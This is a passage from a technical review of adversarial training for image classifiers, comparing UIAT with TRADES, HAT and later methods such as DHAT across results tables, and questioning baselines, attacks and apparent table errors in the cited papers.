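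Such an effect could come from the differences between targets. Suppose two cat pictures have equally strong robust features, but one also has a texture that the network associates with cats and that an attacker can easily remove. The inverse search gives that picture a more confident target. To match both targets, the network has to tell the pictures apart, which it can do by using the texture. TRADES has the same problem with natural targets, but the inverse search may make it worse by strengthening whatever features the network already uses. Freezing the targets, as in one-off UIAT, would preserve these differences between targets even after the network has stopped relying on the texture.

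The analogy fits Zhou and colleagues' method better, because they train on the easier image with its label and don't follow it with an attack that would cancel the added features. In the data model, the weak features of that image would have an average of 0.3, and training on it would increase their weights. Two things should limit the harm: the perturbations change with the model during training, and the method also uses adversarial examples. Still, the risk of harm is another reason to doubt that anti-adversaries halved the robust error.

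UIAT offers no obvious protection against hypocritical changes planted in the training data. Its attack would start from the altered images and use the usual radius of 8/255, the setting in which standard adversarial training failed. Tao and colleagues tested larger radii with standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART, but apparently no one has published such a test with UIAT.

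## Results under standard attacks

Dong and colleagues ran their main tests on a ResNet-18, with a radius of 8/255 for both training and attack. The table gives natural accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.80% / 47.68% | 57.39% / 23.18% | 92.46% / 46.07% |
| TRADES | 82.45% / 48.88% | 54.36% / 23.14% | 90.63% / 52.62% |
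| MART | 82.20% / 48.04% | 54.78% / 24.58% | 89.88% / 48.44% |
| HAT | 84.86% / 48.85% | 58.73% / 23.34% | 92.06% / 52.06% |
| UIAT | 85.01% / 49.11% | 59.55% / 25.73% | 93.28% / 52.45% |
| One-off UIAT | 84.98% / 49.05% | 60.01% / 25.45% | 93.14% / 52.49% |

Under AutoAttack, UIAT improves robust accuracy on two of the three datasets, although Dong and colleagues write that it does so on all three. On CIFAR-10, UIAT leads TRADES by 0.23 points, or 23 of the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-100, it leads TRADES by 2.59 points and MART, the strongest baseline there, by 1.15. On SVHN, it trails TRADES by 0.17 points.

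### How large a lead has to be

The paper gives one figure per method and mentions no repeated runs or error bars, so estimates of chance variation have to come from other work. Waseda and colleagues trained the same defence five times and found a standard deviation of just under half a point. The confidence intervals that Li and colleagues give for TRADES and squeeze training imply a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 points. By that measure, UIAT and TRADES are tied on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and only the CIFAR-100 lead is too large to explain by chance.

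Even that lead may be partly due to a weak baseline. Li and colleagues trained TRADES seven times on the same type of network, and it averaged 49.37% on CIFAR-10 and 24.71% on CIFAR-100. The first figure is higher than UIAT's 49.11%, and the second would cut UIAT's lead on CIFAR-100 from 2.59 points to 1.02. The two papers use different training settings, so the comparison is rough. But Dong and colleagues' TRADES model for CIFAR-100 also has 3.58 points less natural accuracy than Li and colleagues' model, which suggests that better settings were available.

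UIAT's advantage in natural accuracy is larger and more consistent. It beats TRADES by 2.56 points on CIFAR-10, 5.19 on CIFAR-100 and 2.65 on SVHN. However, TRADES can trade some robustness for natural accuracy by lowering its alignment weight $\omega$, so a single TRADES model is a weaker test than HAT, which balances the two better. On CIFAR-10, UIAT beats HAT by only 0.15 points in natural accuracy and 0.26 points under AutoAttack.

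The SVHN result may instead be due to a training setting. On CIFAR, UIAT starts its running average at epoch 75 of 100, but the SVHN runs last only 30 epochs, and Dong and colleagues don't give a starting epoch for them. If the code still used epoch 75, the average never started on SVHN, and the model trained without UIAT's most valuable component.

### Why PGD overstates the lead

UIAT's margin over TRADES depends heavily on the attack. The next table lists this margin in percentage points. C&W is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the wrong classes.

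| Dataset | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +2.56 | +2.42 | +0.81 | +0.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | +5.19 | +3.32 | +3.86 | +2.59 |
| SVHN | +2.65 | +0.08 | +0.36 | −0.17 |

On CIFAR-10, UIAT scores 54.63% under PGD and TRADES scores 52.21%, a lead about ten times as large as under AutoAttack. The lead under AutoAttack is more reliable, because PGD can miss damaging changes and so gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. AutoAttack gives a tighter limit.

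PGD misses some weaknesses because of the loss it maximizes. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class and ignores how the rest is divided. Suppose an attack on a cat picture can reach either of two images:

- In image A, the network gives "cat" 35% and "dog" 30%, and other classes share the rest. The cross-entropy is 1.05.
- In image B, the network gives "cat" 38% and "dog" 40%. The cross-entropy is 0.97.

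PGD selects image A because its loss is higher, although the network still classifies it correctly. C&W uses the difference between class scores, so it selects image B, where "dog" scores higher than "cat". One of the gradient attacks in AutoAttack also uses differences between class scores.

A later test by Zhang, Weng and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with UIAT. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 10 to 50 lowered its accuracy only from 58.66% to 58.05%. Accuracy fell to 54.11% under C&W and 52.17% under AutoAttack. Changing the attack's loss therefore exposed far more weaknesses than adding steps with the same loss.

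PGD overstates the robustness of some methods more than others. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is lower under AutoAttack than under PGD by 5.52 points for UIAT and 5.90 for MART, but only by 3.19 to 3.72 points for standard adversarial training, TRADES and HAT. The contrast is greatest on SVHN, where MART has the highest accuracy under PGD (58.48%) but is 4.18 points behind TRADES under AutoAttack. The reason isn't clear. MART and UIAT both train on images from a cross-entropy attack, as standard adversarial training does, and pull the attacked output towards a soft target, as TRADES does. Perhaps the combination matters, since it trains the network to withstand this particular attack while leaving a lot of probability on wrong classes.

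A PGD score alone isn't enough to show that UIAT is more robust than TRADES. CIFAR-100 is the only one of the three datasets where most of UIAT's PGD lead remains under the stronger attacks.

The UIAT model's high accuracy under PGD does not seem to come from gradients that are useless to the attacker. If it did, adversarial examples made on a different network should do more damage than direct attacks. Zhang, Weng and colleagues tested the model on images made with three other networks, and it kept at least 61.17% accuracy under the transferred 50-step PGD images, compared with 58.05% under the direct attack.

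### What the inverse target contributes

The ablation study shows how much of the result comes from the inverse target. The "alone" rows below use neither the feature term nor the running average, so their training differs from standard adversarial training only by the KL term with the inverse target. All results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Version | Natural | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
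| Standard adversarial training | 83.80% | 51.40% | 47.68% |
| Single-image inverse target alone | 83.97% | 53.98% | 48.33% |
| Class-universal inverse target alone | 85.19% | 53.56% | 47.63% |
| Full UIAT | 85.01% | 54.63% | 49.11% |
| TRADES | 82.45% | 52.21% | 48.88% |

Adding the class-universal inverse target to standard adversarial training raises natural accuracy by 1.39 points and accuracy under PGD by 2.16 points, but leaves accuracy under AutoAttack almost unchanged (−0.05 points). Testing only with PGD would therefore give the false impression that the inverse target makes the network more robust.

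The single-image version does slightly better under AutoAttack. It scores 0.65 points above standard adversarial training, a difference that could be chance, and 0.55 points below TRADES. Neither form of the inverse target beats TRADES alone.

The lead comes from the feature term and the running average, which together add 1.48 points to the class-universal version. Most of that gain comes from averaging, since the feature term adds only 0.28 points when averaging is already used.

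Without the other two components, the single-image target scores 0.70 points higher under AutoAttack than the class-universal one, but Dong and colleagues add those components only to the class-universal version. If the components helped the single-image version as much, it would reach about 49.8%. The single-image version takes 29% longer to train, which some users would accept for a gain of that size.

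The more serious omission is still a control run that uses natural targets with UIAT's loss, attack and averaging. The control can't include the feature term, which only shapes the inverse perturbation, so its score should be compared with the 48.83% that UIAT reached without that term. Until someone runs this control, the ablation shows that averaging helps UIAT, but not that UIAT needs inverse adversaries.

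### Who gains among the hard images

Dong and colleagues attribute UIAT's success mainly to better accuracy on the hard half of the test images. In their comparison, the accuracy gap between easy and hard images under PGD was 73.6 points for TRADES and 69.4 for one-off UIAT.

We can check this using the published accuracies. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two halves, so the overall figure and the gap between the halves determine both. The figures below assume that the plots show the same models as the main results. The natural figures also assume that the network classifies the whole easy half correctly before an attack, which is very likely when it classifies more than 80% of all images correctly.

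| Model | Easy half, PGD | Hard half, natural | Hard half, PGD | Lost to the attack in the hard half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 89.0% | 64.9% | 15.4% | 49.5 points |
| One-off UIAT | 89.5% | 70.0% | 20.1% | 49.9 points |

UIAT narrows the gap between easy and hard images under attack, gaining 4.7 points on the hard half and 0.5 on the easy half. But it already classifies about 5 points more of the hard half correctly before the attack, and the attack lowers both models' accuracy by almost the same amount. The narrower gap therefore reflects better natural accuracy on hard images, not greater resistance to attack on the images the network classifies correctly.

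This is still a benefit, and it fits the idea that inverse targets help the network learn images it would otherwise misclassify, but it may not extend to stronger attacks. Over the whole test set, one-off UIAT leads TRADES by 2.58 points under PGD but by only 0.17 under AutoAttack. The gain on the hard half must therefore be much smaller under AutoAttack, unless a loss on the easy half offsets it.

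### Training at larger radii

UIAT's results look better when training and attack both use a larger radius. These ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 again list natural accuracy first, then AutoAttack accuracy.

| Radius | TRADES | HAT | UIAT | UIAT's lead over HAT under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 82.45% / 48.88% | 84.86% / 48.85% | 85.01% / 49.11% | 0.26 |
| 10/255 | 82.28% / 38.55% | 81.94% / 40.12% | 82.79% / 40.61% | 0.49 |
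| 12/255 | 79.37% / 31.84% | 79.43% / 33.28% | 79.50% / 34.32% | 1.04 |
| 16/255 | 74.89% / 18.70% | 74.45% / 19.42% | 74.29% / 21.82% | 2.40 |

UIAT's lead over TRADES jumps from 0.23 points at 8/255 to 2.06 at 10/255, but the TRADES figures are odd. Between those radii, HAT loses 2.92 points of natural accuracy and UIAT loses 2.22, while TRADES loses only 0.17. TRADES then loses 2.91 points from 10/255 to 12/255, much like the others. The TRADES models at the larger radii may have used a smaller alignment weight, which would preserve natural accuracy and reduce robustness. HAT is therefore the safer comparison.

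Against HAT, the lead grows steadily with the training radius, from 0.26 points to 2.40, while natural accuracy stays about equal at the two largest radii. The growing lead follows from Dong and colleagues' original argument. A larger training radius makes the network misclassify more natural images, about 15% of the test set at 8/255 and 26% at 16/255. A method that aligns with natural outputs would have a wrong target for each of those images.

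These results fit less well with the earlier alternative explanation, that an inverse target simply pulls harder. The paper gives only one inverse radius, 4/255. If that radius stayed fixed, the inverse target in a linear model would pull 1.5 times as hard as the natural one at an attack radius of 8/255 but only 1.25 times as hard at 16/255, so the benefit should shrink as the attack radius grows. These runs are the paper's best evidence that wrong targets matter, but HAT and UIAT differ in more than their targets. For example, HAT has a label term on the natural image, while UIAT has one on the attacked image.

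### Attacks stronger than those in training

Dong and colleagues trained models with one-off UIAT and TRADES at a radius of 8/255, then ran AutoAttack at radii from 0 to 16/255. UIAT was more robust than TRADES up to the training radius but less robust beyond it.

The switch at the training radius is probably a coincidence. One-off UIAT leads by 2.53 points with no attack and by 0.17 at 8/255. If the lead kept shrinking at the same rate, it would reach zero at about 8.6/255. UIAT has higher natural accuracy but loses accuracy faster as the attack grows, so the two curves have to cross somewhere, and they happen to cross near the usual test radius.

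Two TRADES models with different values of $\omega$ could produce a similar crossing. Comparing one UIAT model with one TRADES model at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is therefore not enough to determine whether UIAT's trade-off is better or just different.

Dong and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that adversarial changes are supposed to be invisible, so small ones matter more. That is reasonable if the defender knows that attacks will stay within 8/255. If larger attacks are possible, the results support training UIAT at 12/255, where it beat TRADES under AutoAttack in all three tests. Training at the larger radius lowered natural accuracy from 85.01% to 79.50%.

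### Synthetic images and larger networks

The next experiment adds a million synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Synthetic images make up 70% of the training images on CIFAR-10 and 60% on CIFAR-100. Each network trains for 400 epochs and is evaluated using an average of its weights over recent updates. The baselines are HAT and a training recipe by Rebuffi and colleagues. PRN-18 is a network closely related to ResNet-18.

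| Dataset and network | Rebuffi and colleagues | HAT | UIAT | One-off UIAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PRN-18 | 83.53% / 56.66% | 86.86% / 57.09% | 87.34% / 58.46% | 87.10% / 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 85.97% / 60.73% | 88.16% / 60.97% | 88.93% / 61.32% | 88.50% / 61.40% |
| CIFAR-100, PRN-18 | 56.87% / 28.50% | 61.50% / 28.88% | 62.20% / 29.40% | 61.54% / 28.90% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 59.18% / 30.81% | 62.21% / 31.16% | 63.26% / 31.18% | 62.45% / 31.43% |

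UIAT's accuracy under AutoAttack is higher than HAT's by 1.37 points on CIFAR-10 with the small network and by 0.35 points with the large one. On CIFAR-100, the lead falls from 0.52 points with the small network to 0.02 points, or two test images, with the large one. UIAT's lead in natural accuracy varies less, from 0.48 to 1.05 points across the four settings.

The CIFAR-100 result doesn't fit well with the theory that wrong targets cause the trouble. Even the large network misclassifies about 37% of the natural test images, far more than any of the CIFAR-10 models, so better targets should have plenty of room to help. It may misclassify fewer of its training images, which supply the targets. But the large CIFAR-100 gain with ResNet-18 doesn't carry over to this setting.

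It is also unclear how UIAT's averaging works with so many images. On CIFAR-10, an epoch still contains 50,000 images, 35,000 of them synthetic, so a given synthetic image appears about once every 29 epochs, and less than twice on average after averaging starts at epoch 350. The formula combines each image's target with its target from the previous epoch, which most synthetic images don't have. The one-off version has the same problem, since epoch 320 covers only 3.5% of the synthetic images. Dong and colleagues don't explain how they adapted either version, so anyone reimplementing them would have to find their own solution.

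UIAT's gains are smaller than those from changing the training setup or the network. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 49.11% with the basic ResNet-18 setup to 58.46% with the similar-sized PRN-18, because of the synthetic images, longer training and weight averaging. The larger network adds another 2.86 points. The largest difference between UIAT and any baseline in this experiment is 1.80 points under AutoAttack. A comparison between methods therefore means little unless they use the same network, data and training schedule.

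### Later re-runs

Zhang, Weng and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICCV conference in 2025, trained UIAT again as a baseline for their own method. Luo and colleagues, an overlapping group, repeated most of those figures in 2026 and added new settings. Their baselines include MART and four methods that the original paper did not test:

- Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) also makes small damaging changes to the network's weights during training.
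- Self-guided label refinement (SGLR) softens the training labels using the network's own predictions.
- Class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (CFA) adjusts the training settings for each class.
- Feature separation and recalibration (FSR) tries to recover useful information from features that an attack has disturbed.

The table compares UIAT with the most robust of these five baselines in each setting. It leaves out the two groups' own methods, which score higher than UIAT throughout. The last two rows come from Luo and colleagues.

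| Dataset and network | UIAT, AutoAttack | Best earlier baseline | Difference | Natural accuracy, UIAT vs. that baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 52.17% | SGLR, 52.07% | +0.10 | 82.94% vs. 85.76% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 29.03% | AWP, 28.90% | +0.13 | 57.65% vs. 57.94% |
| ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 40.18% | AWP, 40.02% | +0.16 | 62.64% vs. 64.25% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 51.00% | AWP, 50.80% | +0.20 | 78.42% vs. 75.59% |
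| CIFAR-10, Inception-V3 | 51.23% | SGLR, 50.73% | +0.50 | 75.19% vs. 80.62% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 45.27% | AWP, 45.97% | −0.70 | 68.46% vs. 67.14% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 52.92% | AWP, 53.90% | −0.98 | 83.20% vs. 85.57% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 46.38% | SGLR, 47.30% | −0.92 | 66.87% vs. 67.14% |

(The ViT-B/16 row carries a stated radius of 8/255, twice that of the other ImageNet row. Its accuracy is nevertheless higher, so the stated radius may be a mistake.)

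UIAT comes first in five of the eight settings, a respectable result against five other methods. But it leads by at most half a point, and it trails by 0.70 to 0.98 points where it loses. It beats AWP alone in six settings and loses to it in two, and the average difference across all eight is zero. Its CIFAR-10 lead over SGLR is especially uncertain, because another table by Zhang, Weng and colleagues lists what should be the same UIAT model at 52.07%, the same score as SGLR.

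Like UIAT, SGLR trains the network on soft labels derived from its own predictions, but it doesn't use inverse adversaries. It nearly matches UIAT under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and has 2.82 points more natural accuracy, which makes it more plausible that softer labels account for much of UIAT's benefit. SGLR differs from UIAT in other ways too, so this comparison can't replace the missing control.

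### The missing natural accuracy

UIAT's most consistent strength in the original paper was its high natural accuracy, which largely disappears in the re-runs. On CIFAR-10, UIAT reaches 82.94% with a WRN-28-10, 2.07 points below the original result with the much smaller ResNet-18. MART, which both papers tested, gains 0.79 points of natural accuracy from the same change of network and settings, so UIAT loses 2.86 points relative to MART. UIAT is still more robust than MART under AutoAttack, by 1.50 points in the re-run compared with 1.07 in the original.

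An ablation by Zhang, Weng and colleagues contains an even lower figure. Its baseline row, which they treat as UIAT, has 78.03% natural accuracy and 48.35% under AutoAttack. They don't name the network, but their own method's scores in that table match none of their results on the four other networks, which leaves ResNet-18. The original UIAT figures for ResNet-18 were 85.01% and 49.11%, so natural accuracy is seven points lower in the ablation, while robust accuracy is roughly the same.

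The learning-rate schedule could explain part of the loss. Both papers train for 100 epochs, and the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, has a maximum of 0.1 in both. Dong and colleagues change the rate gradually with a cyclic schedule. Zhang, Weng and colleagues keep it at 0.1, then divide it by ten at epoch 80 and again at epoch 90. A network's accuracy usually improves sharply after such a drop.

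That schedule works badly with a running average that starts at epoch 75. The network's output from epoch 74, before the first drop, dominates the target for several epochs, so the network is trained to match an older, less accurate version of itself during part of its best training period. Zhang, Weng and colleagues don't state when averaging starts in their UIAT runs, so this may not be what happened. Starting the average a few epochs after the first drop would test this explanation, and is worth trying anyway when using UIAT with a stepped schedule.

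### How much weight the re-runs can bear

The re-runs used the same training setup for every method, and that setup may not be the best one for any of them. Luo and colleagues also trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra unlabelled images. UIAT reached 55.20% under AutoAttack, 0.95 points ahead of the next-best earlier method. Li and colleagues had already reached 59.54% with a TRADES-style loss, the same type of network and the same number of extra images. Every result in Luo and colleagues' comparison with extra images was more than four points lower than that, so better settings could easily change the order of the methods. The re-runs also leave out TRADES, which came closest to UIAT on CIFAR-10 in the original paper.

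Some of the figures need an explanation before anyone relies on them. Zhang, Weng and colleagues trained seven methods with 50,000 synthetic images on both a ResNet-18 and a WRN-28-10. In the CIFAR-10 results, the larger network scores exactly 2.50 points higher under AutoAttack for all seven:

| Method | ResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 49.45% | 51.95% | 2.50 |
| AWP | 50.79% | 53.29% | 2.50 |
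| FSR | 50.53% | 53.03% | 2.50 |
| CFA | 50.85% | 53.35% | 2.50 |
| UIAT | 52.09% | 54.59% | 2.50 |
| SGLR | 51.27% | 53.77% | 2.50 |
| Their own method | 54.42% | 56.92% | 2.50 |

Fourteen separately trained networks would not normally produce this pattern, since even two runs of the same method differ by a few tenths of a point. On CIFAR-100, the difference is again exactly 2.50 points for four of the methods, including UIAT. Luo and colleagues reprint these results.

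Their transfer tests, which attack one network with images made on another, show a similar regularity. Luo and colleagues added results for MART and SGLR to the earlier ones for UIAT. Across eighteen comparisons, covering three pairs of networks and six attacks, MART scores 1.80 points below UIAT in sixteen and 1.90 below in two, while SGLR scores 0.20 or 0.30 points above UIAT in all of them.

It is unclear from the patterns how the figures came about, and the cause could be a copying or processing error. The main WRN-28-10 results don't have these patterns, but the tables that do can't be used as independent evidence for or against UIAT's rank. Zhang, Weng and colleagues have released code for their method, so other researchers could repeat the comparison with TRADES included and several runs of each method.

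## Overfitting and reliance on image backgrounds

In long adversarial training runs, robust accuracy on test images often peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this pattern, called robust overfitting, in a ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD. Dong and colleagues report that one-off UIAT largely avoids it, but Zhang, Weng and colleagues argue that inverse adversaries make overfitting worse because they lead the network to rely on image backgrounds.

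### The 200-epoch runs

Dong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, one with standard adversarial training and one with one-off UIAT, and plotted their errors on training and test images. Under PGD, the standard network overfitted severely, while the UIAT network had no sharp drop in robust accuracy.

They give two possible reasons. The first is that UIAT gives a better target to training images with a large loss, and earlier research traced robust overfitting to those images. The second is the running average, but that cannot explain this plot because the one-off version doesn't use one.

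The one-off version has frozen targets, which are even steadier than averaged ones. If the switch came at the same point as in the shorter and longer runs, the targets froze at epoch 160, and the network spent its last 40 epochs learning fixed soft labels. That alone could limit overfitting, because training on a fixed soft target doesn't push the network to memorize an image until it is fully confident. Frozen natural targets would have the same effect and would usually be even softer. The plot doesn't include that control, or TRADES and MART, which also use soft targets.

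Saving the network at its best checkpoint also avoids much of the damage from overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* compares the best and last checkpoints of several defences. One of them, BETA-AT, doesn't suffer from robust overfitting, and it clearly beats the baselines at the last checkpoint but only matches them at the best one. Preventing overfitting therefore makes training easier to manage, but doesn't necessarily produce a more robust network than early stopping would.

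*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) chooses the best checkpoint by accuracy under ten-step PGD, and warns that the last checkpoint may do better under other attacks. This matters for UIAT because its lead over TRADES on CIFAR-10 is ten times as large under PGD as under AutoAttack. Comparing the best and last checkpoints under AutoAttack would show how much UIAT helps.

### Gaps between training and test robustness

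Zhang, Weng and colleagues measured the robust generalization gap, which is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set. The table gives this gap in percentage points.

| Dataset and network | MART | AWP | SGLR | UIAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 9.52 | 6.90 | 9.38 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 9.96 | 7.87 | 15.67 | 11.70 |
| ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 13.76 | 12.82 | 19.72 | 14.68 |
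| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.57 | 3.91 | 5.21 | 2.99 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 3.60 | 3.47 | 3.94 | 3.57 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception-V3 | 5.91 | 4.07 | 5.00 | 3.70 |

These gaps are consistent with the 200-epoch plot, because a network can be eight points more robust on its training images than on its test images even if its test robustness never declined. But they do show that networks trained with UIAT still overfit a lot in the wider sense of doing better on training images than on test images, especially on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

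These results are weaker evidence that inverse adversaries are the cause. MART aligns with natural images, and its gap is larger than UIAT's on all four CIFAR-10 networks. On ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, UIAT has the smallest gap of the six earlier methods tested. UIAT's gap is larger than MART's only on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by 1.74 and 0.92 points. The table also lacks what would be the most informative comparisons, standard adversarial training and a version of UIAT with natural targets.

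A small gap isn't an advantage by itself, since a network that learned nothing would have no gap. Zhang, Weng and colleagues combined their method with CFA and raised its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.10% to 54.05%, but the gap grew from 3.51 to 6.33 points.

### How the background can raise confidence

An inverse adversary can change every pixel, including those in the background, so background pixels add to the gradient sum that limits how far the search can reduce a wrong class's lead. If the background covers 60% of the picture and each of its pixels has half the influence of an object pixel, the background supplies $0.30/(0.30+0.40)$, or 43%, of the possible reduction.

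The alignment target is a list of probabilities that doesn't identify which parts of the image produced the confidence. For example, if one sheep stands on grass and another in a car park, the search may raise confidence more for the sheep on grass. The network can then match both targets by relying on the grass, just as it could rely on texture in the earlier cat example. UIAT's class-universal perturbations could worsen this, because a shared pattern can strengthen a typical background more easily than an object whose position varies.

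To test whether this happens, Zhang, Weng and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which maps the image regions that contribute most to a class score. They compared a UIAT network with a standard adversarially trained one on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and increased the inverse radius step by step. At each step, they measured how much the network's map overlapped with the foreground and with the background, using intersection over union (the area two regions share divided by their combined area).

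As the radius grew, the UIAT network's overlap with the background increased markedly, but its overlap with the foreground did not improve compared with the standard network.

This test's weakness is that it also uses activation maps to define the foreground. Zhang, Weng and colleagues count regions with high class activation as foreground and regions with low activation as background, without human annotations of where the object is.

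This can make a network seem to rely more on the background when it doesn't. Imagine a picture divided into 100 cells, with a sheep covering 50 of them. On the natural image, the activation map covers only the 30 cells around the sheep's head, so the other 70 cells count as background, including 20 that show the sheep. If the inverse perturbation spreads the map to cover exactly the whole sheep, overlap with the background rises from 0% to 20%, and overlap with the foreground falls from 100% to 60%.

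A broader map alone wouldn't explain why the UIAT network changes more than the one with standard training. But the UIAT network may simply respond more strongly to inverse perturbations, as Dong and colleagues observed. Object outlines drawn by people or by a segmentation model would give a better test.

The gap is also a poor measure of reliance on backgrounds. Zhang, Weng and colleagues treat a larger gap as a sign of stronger spurious correlations, cues that go with a label but aren't part of the object. But CIFAR-10's training and test images come from the same source. If ships appear on water in both, a network that relies on water does well on both, and the gap stays small. Only background details peculiar to the training images would widen it. A test set with swapped backgrounds would measure the reliance directly.

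### The effect of a larger inverse radius

The next experiment varied the inverse radius $\varepsilon'$ in UIAT, using a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. The last row is DHAT, the fix that Zhang, Weng and colleagues propose.

| Method | Inverse radius | Training AutoAttack | Test AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIAT | 4/255 | 61.45% | 52.07% | 9.38 |
| UIAT | 8/255 | 62.87% | 51.33% | 11.54 |
| UIAT | 12/255 | 65.28% | 50.85% | 14.43 |
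| DHAT | 4/255 | 56.61% | 53.10% | 3.51 |

Tripling the radius raises robust accuracy by 3.83 points on the training images and lowers it by 1.22 points on the test images, which widens the gap between the two by 5.05 points.

The columns labelled "PGD-10" in the original table appear to hold natural accuracies. They list test accuracies of 82.94% for UIAT and 83.95% for DHAT, which match the natural accuracies in the main results. The accuracies under ten-step PGD in the main results are 58.66% and 60.49%. If the columns do hold natural accuracies, the UIAT figures still show overfitting, with training accuracy rising from 90.53% to 94.90% while test accuracy falls from 82.94% to 81.72%.

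The other fault is in the first UIAT row, which lists a test accuracy of 52.07% and a gap of 9.38 points. In the main results, those figures belong to SGLR, while UIAT has a test accuracy of 52.17% and a gap of 7.92 points, so someone may have copied the wrong row. With the main UIAT result, the trend remains and the gap grows faster.

Luo and colleagues later tried inverse radii from 2/255 to 16/255 and found that 4/255 worked best for every method they plotted. This is the first direct support for the radius that Dong and colleagues chose. UIAT's accuracy fell to about 40.5% at 16/255, compared with 50.85% at 12/255 in the earlier experiment. Either accuracy drops sharply between those two radii or the experiments' results are inconsistent.

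Neither experiment shows that backgrounds cause the decline. A larger radius also makes the target more confident. Raising the target probability for the correct class from 60% to 90% raises the prediction that minimizes the UIAT loss from 69% to 92%, which encourages memorization of the training images. An experiment could separate the two explanations by enlarging the radius and then softening the target until its average confidence returned to the old level. If the gap still grew, confidence alone could not be the cause.

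### DHAT: subtracting the background

DHAT stands for debiased high-confidence adversarial training. Zhang, Weng and colleagues start from single-image inverse adversaries and remove the background's contribution from the target:

1. Make a Grad-CAM map of the natural image with a small pretrained network.
2. Blank out the pixels of the inverse adversary where the map is above a threshold. This removes the supposed foreground and leaves a background-only picture $\check{x}_B$.
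3. Run the network being trained on this picture to get its background logits $\check{z}_B$. (Logits are the class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities.)
4. Subtract them from the logits of the full inverse adversary, $\check{z}^* = \check{z} - \check{z}_B$.
5. Turn $\check{z}^*$ into probabilities and use them as the alignment target.
6. Add a term that pushes the full logits away from the direction of the background logits.

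An invented example with three classes (cat, dog and bird) shows what the subtraction does. In the first cat picture, the background is a sofa, which also suggests "cat". The logits are $(4, 1, 0)$ for the full picture and $(1.5, 0.5, 0)$ for the background. In the second cat picture, the background is a lawn, which suggests "dog". The logits are $(3, 2.5, 0)$ for the full picture and $(0.5, 1.5, 0)$ for the background.

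| Share of the background logits subtracted | Target for "cat", sofa | Target for "cat", lawn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 60.4% |
| Half | 89.2% | 69.8% |
| All, as in DHAT | 82.1% | 76.6% |

In the lawn example, the subtraction improves the target by removing misleading evidence. In the sofa example, it softens the target in a way that is hard to distinguish from ordinary softening. Multiplying the original logits by 0.65 would lower the probability of "cat" to 82.2% without a mask. If most backgrounds support the correct class, DHAT may reduce overfitting mainly by softening its targets.

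The term in step 6, foreground logit orthogonal enhancement, is

$$L_{FLOE} = -\left\| \check{z} - \frac{\check{z} \cdot \check{z}_B}{\|\check{z}_B\|^2}\, \check{z}_B \right\|$$

The fraction projects the full logits onto the background logits, and the norm measures the component left over, which is orthogonal to the background logits. Because of the minus sign, training favors making this component longer. The network can do that by turning the two sets of logits away from each other, but also by enlarging all its logits, since doubling $\check{z}$ doubles the component without changing the angle. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this by limiting their geometric argument to logits of controlled size. The term also needs gradients through the network's output on the inverse adversary, so a full stop-gradient there would disable it.

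DHAT's complete loss is the sum of the adversarial training loss, the KL divergence from the debiased target, and the orthogonality term. The last two terms each have a weight of 1. DHAT leaves out UIAT's running average. On CIFAR-10, DHAT reaches 53.10% under AutoAttack with a gap of 3.51 points, while UIAT reaches 52.17% with a gap of 7.92 points.

Adding the gap to the test accuracy gives the robust accuracy on the training set, which is 60.09% for UIAT and 56.61% for DHAT. DHAT narrows the gap by 4.41 points, of which 3.48 come from lower accuracy on the training images and 0.93 from higher accuracy on the test images. DHAT therefore regularizes strongly but improves robustness modestly.

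In an ablation on a smaller network, the two parts of the repair improve robustness by similar amounts. Accuracy under AutoAttack rises from a baseline of 48.35% to 49.47% with subtraction alone, 49.73% with the orthogonality term alone, and 50.25% with both. The gap falls from 3.84 points to 0.81. The ablation does not test softening the targets without a mask, or blanking out a random region of the same size.

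The best evidence that mask location matters is that better masks make DHAT more robust. With masks from SAM, a large pretrained segmentation model, DHAT reaches 56.38% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3.28 points higher than with Grad-CAM masks. This gain is more than three times DHAT's original lead over UIAT. But part of it could come from SAM masks covering a different share of the image, which changes how much DHAT subtracts.

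### HICAT: subtracting only harmful background

A background isn't always misleading. Luo and colleagues took 50 images from each ImageNet class, removed the backgrounds using SAM masks, and measured the change in accuracy. In a significant share of the classes, accuracy dropped. In others it barely changed or even improved. (Some of the drop may simply reflect how strange an object looks without any background.)

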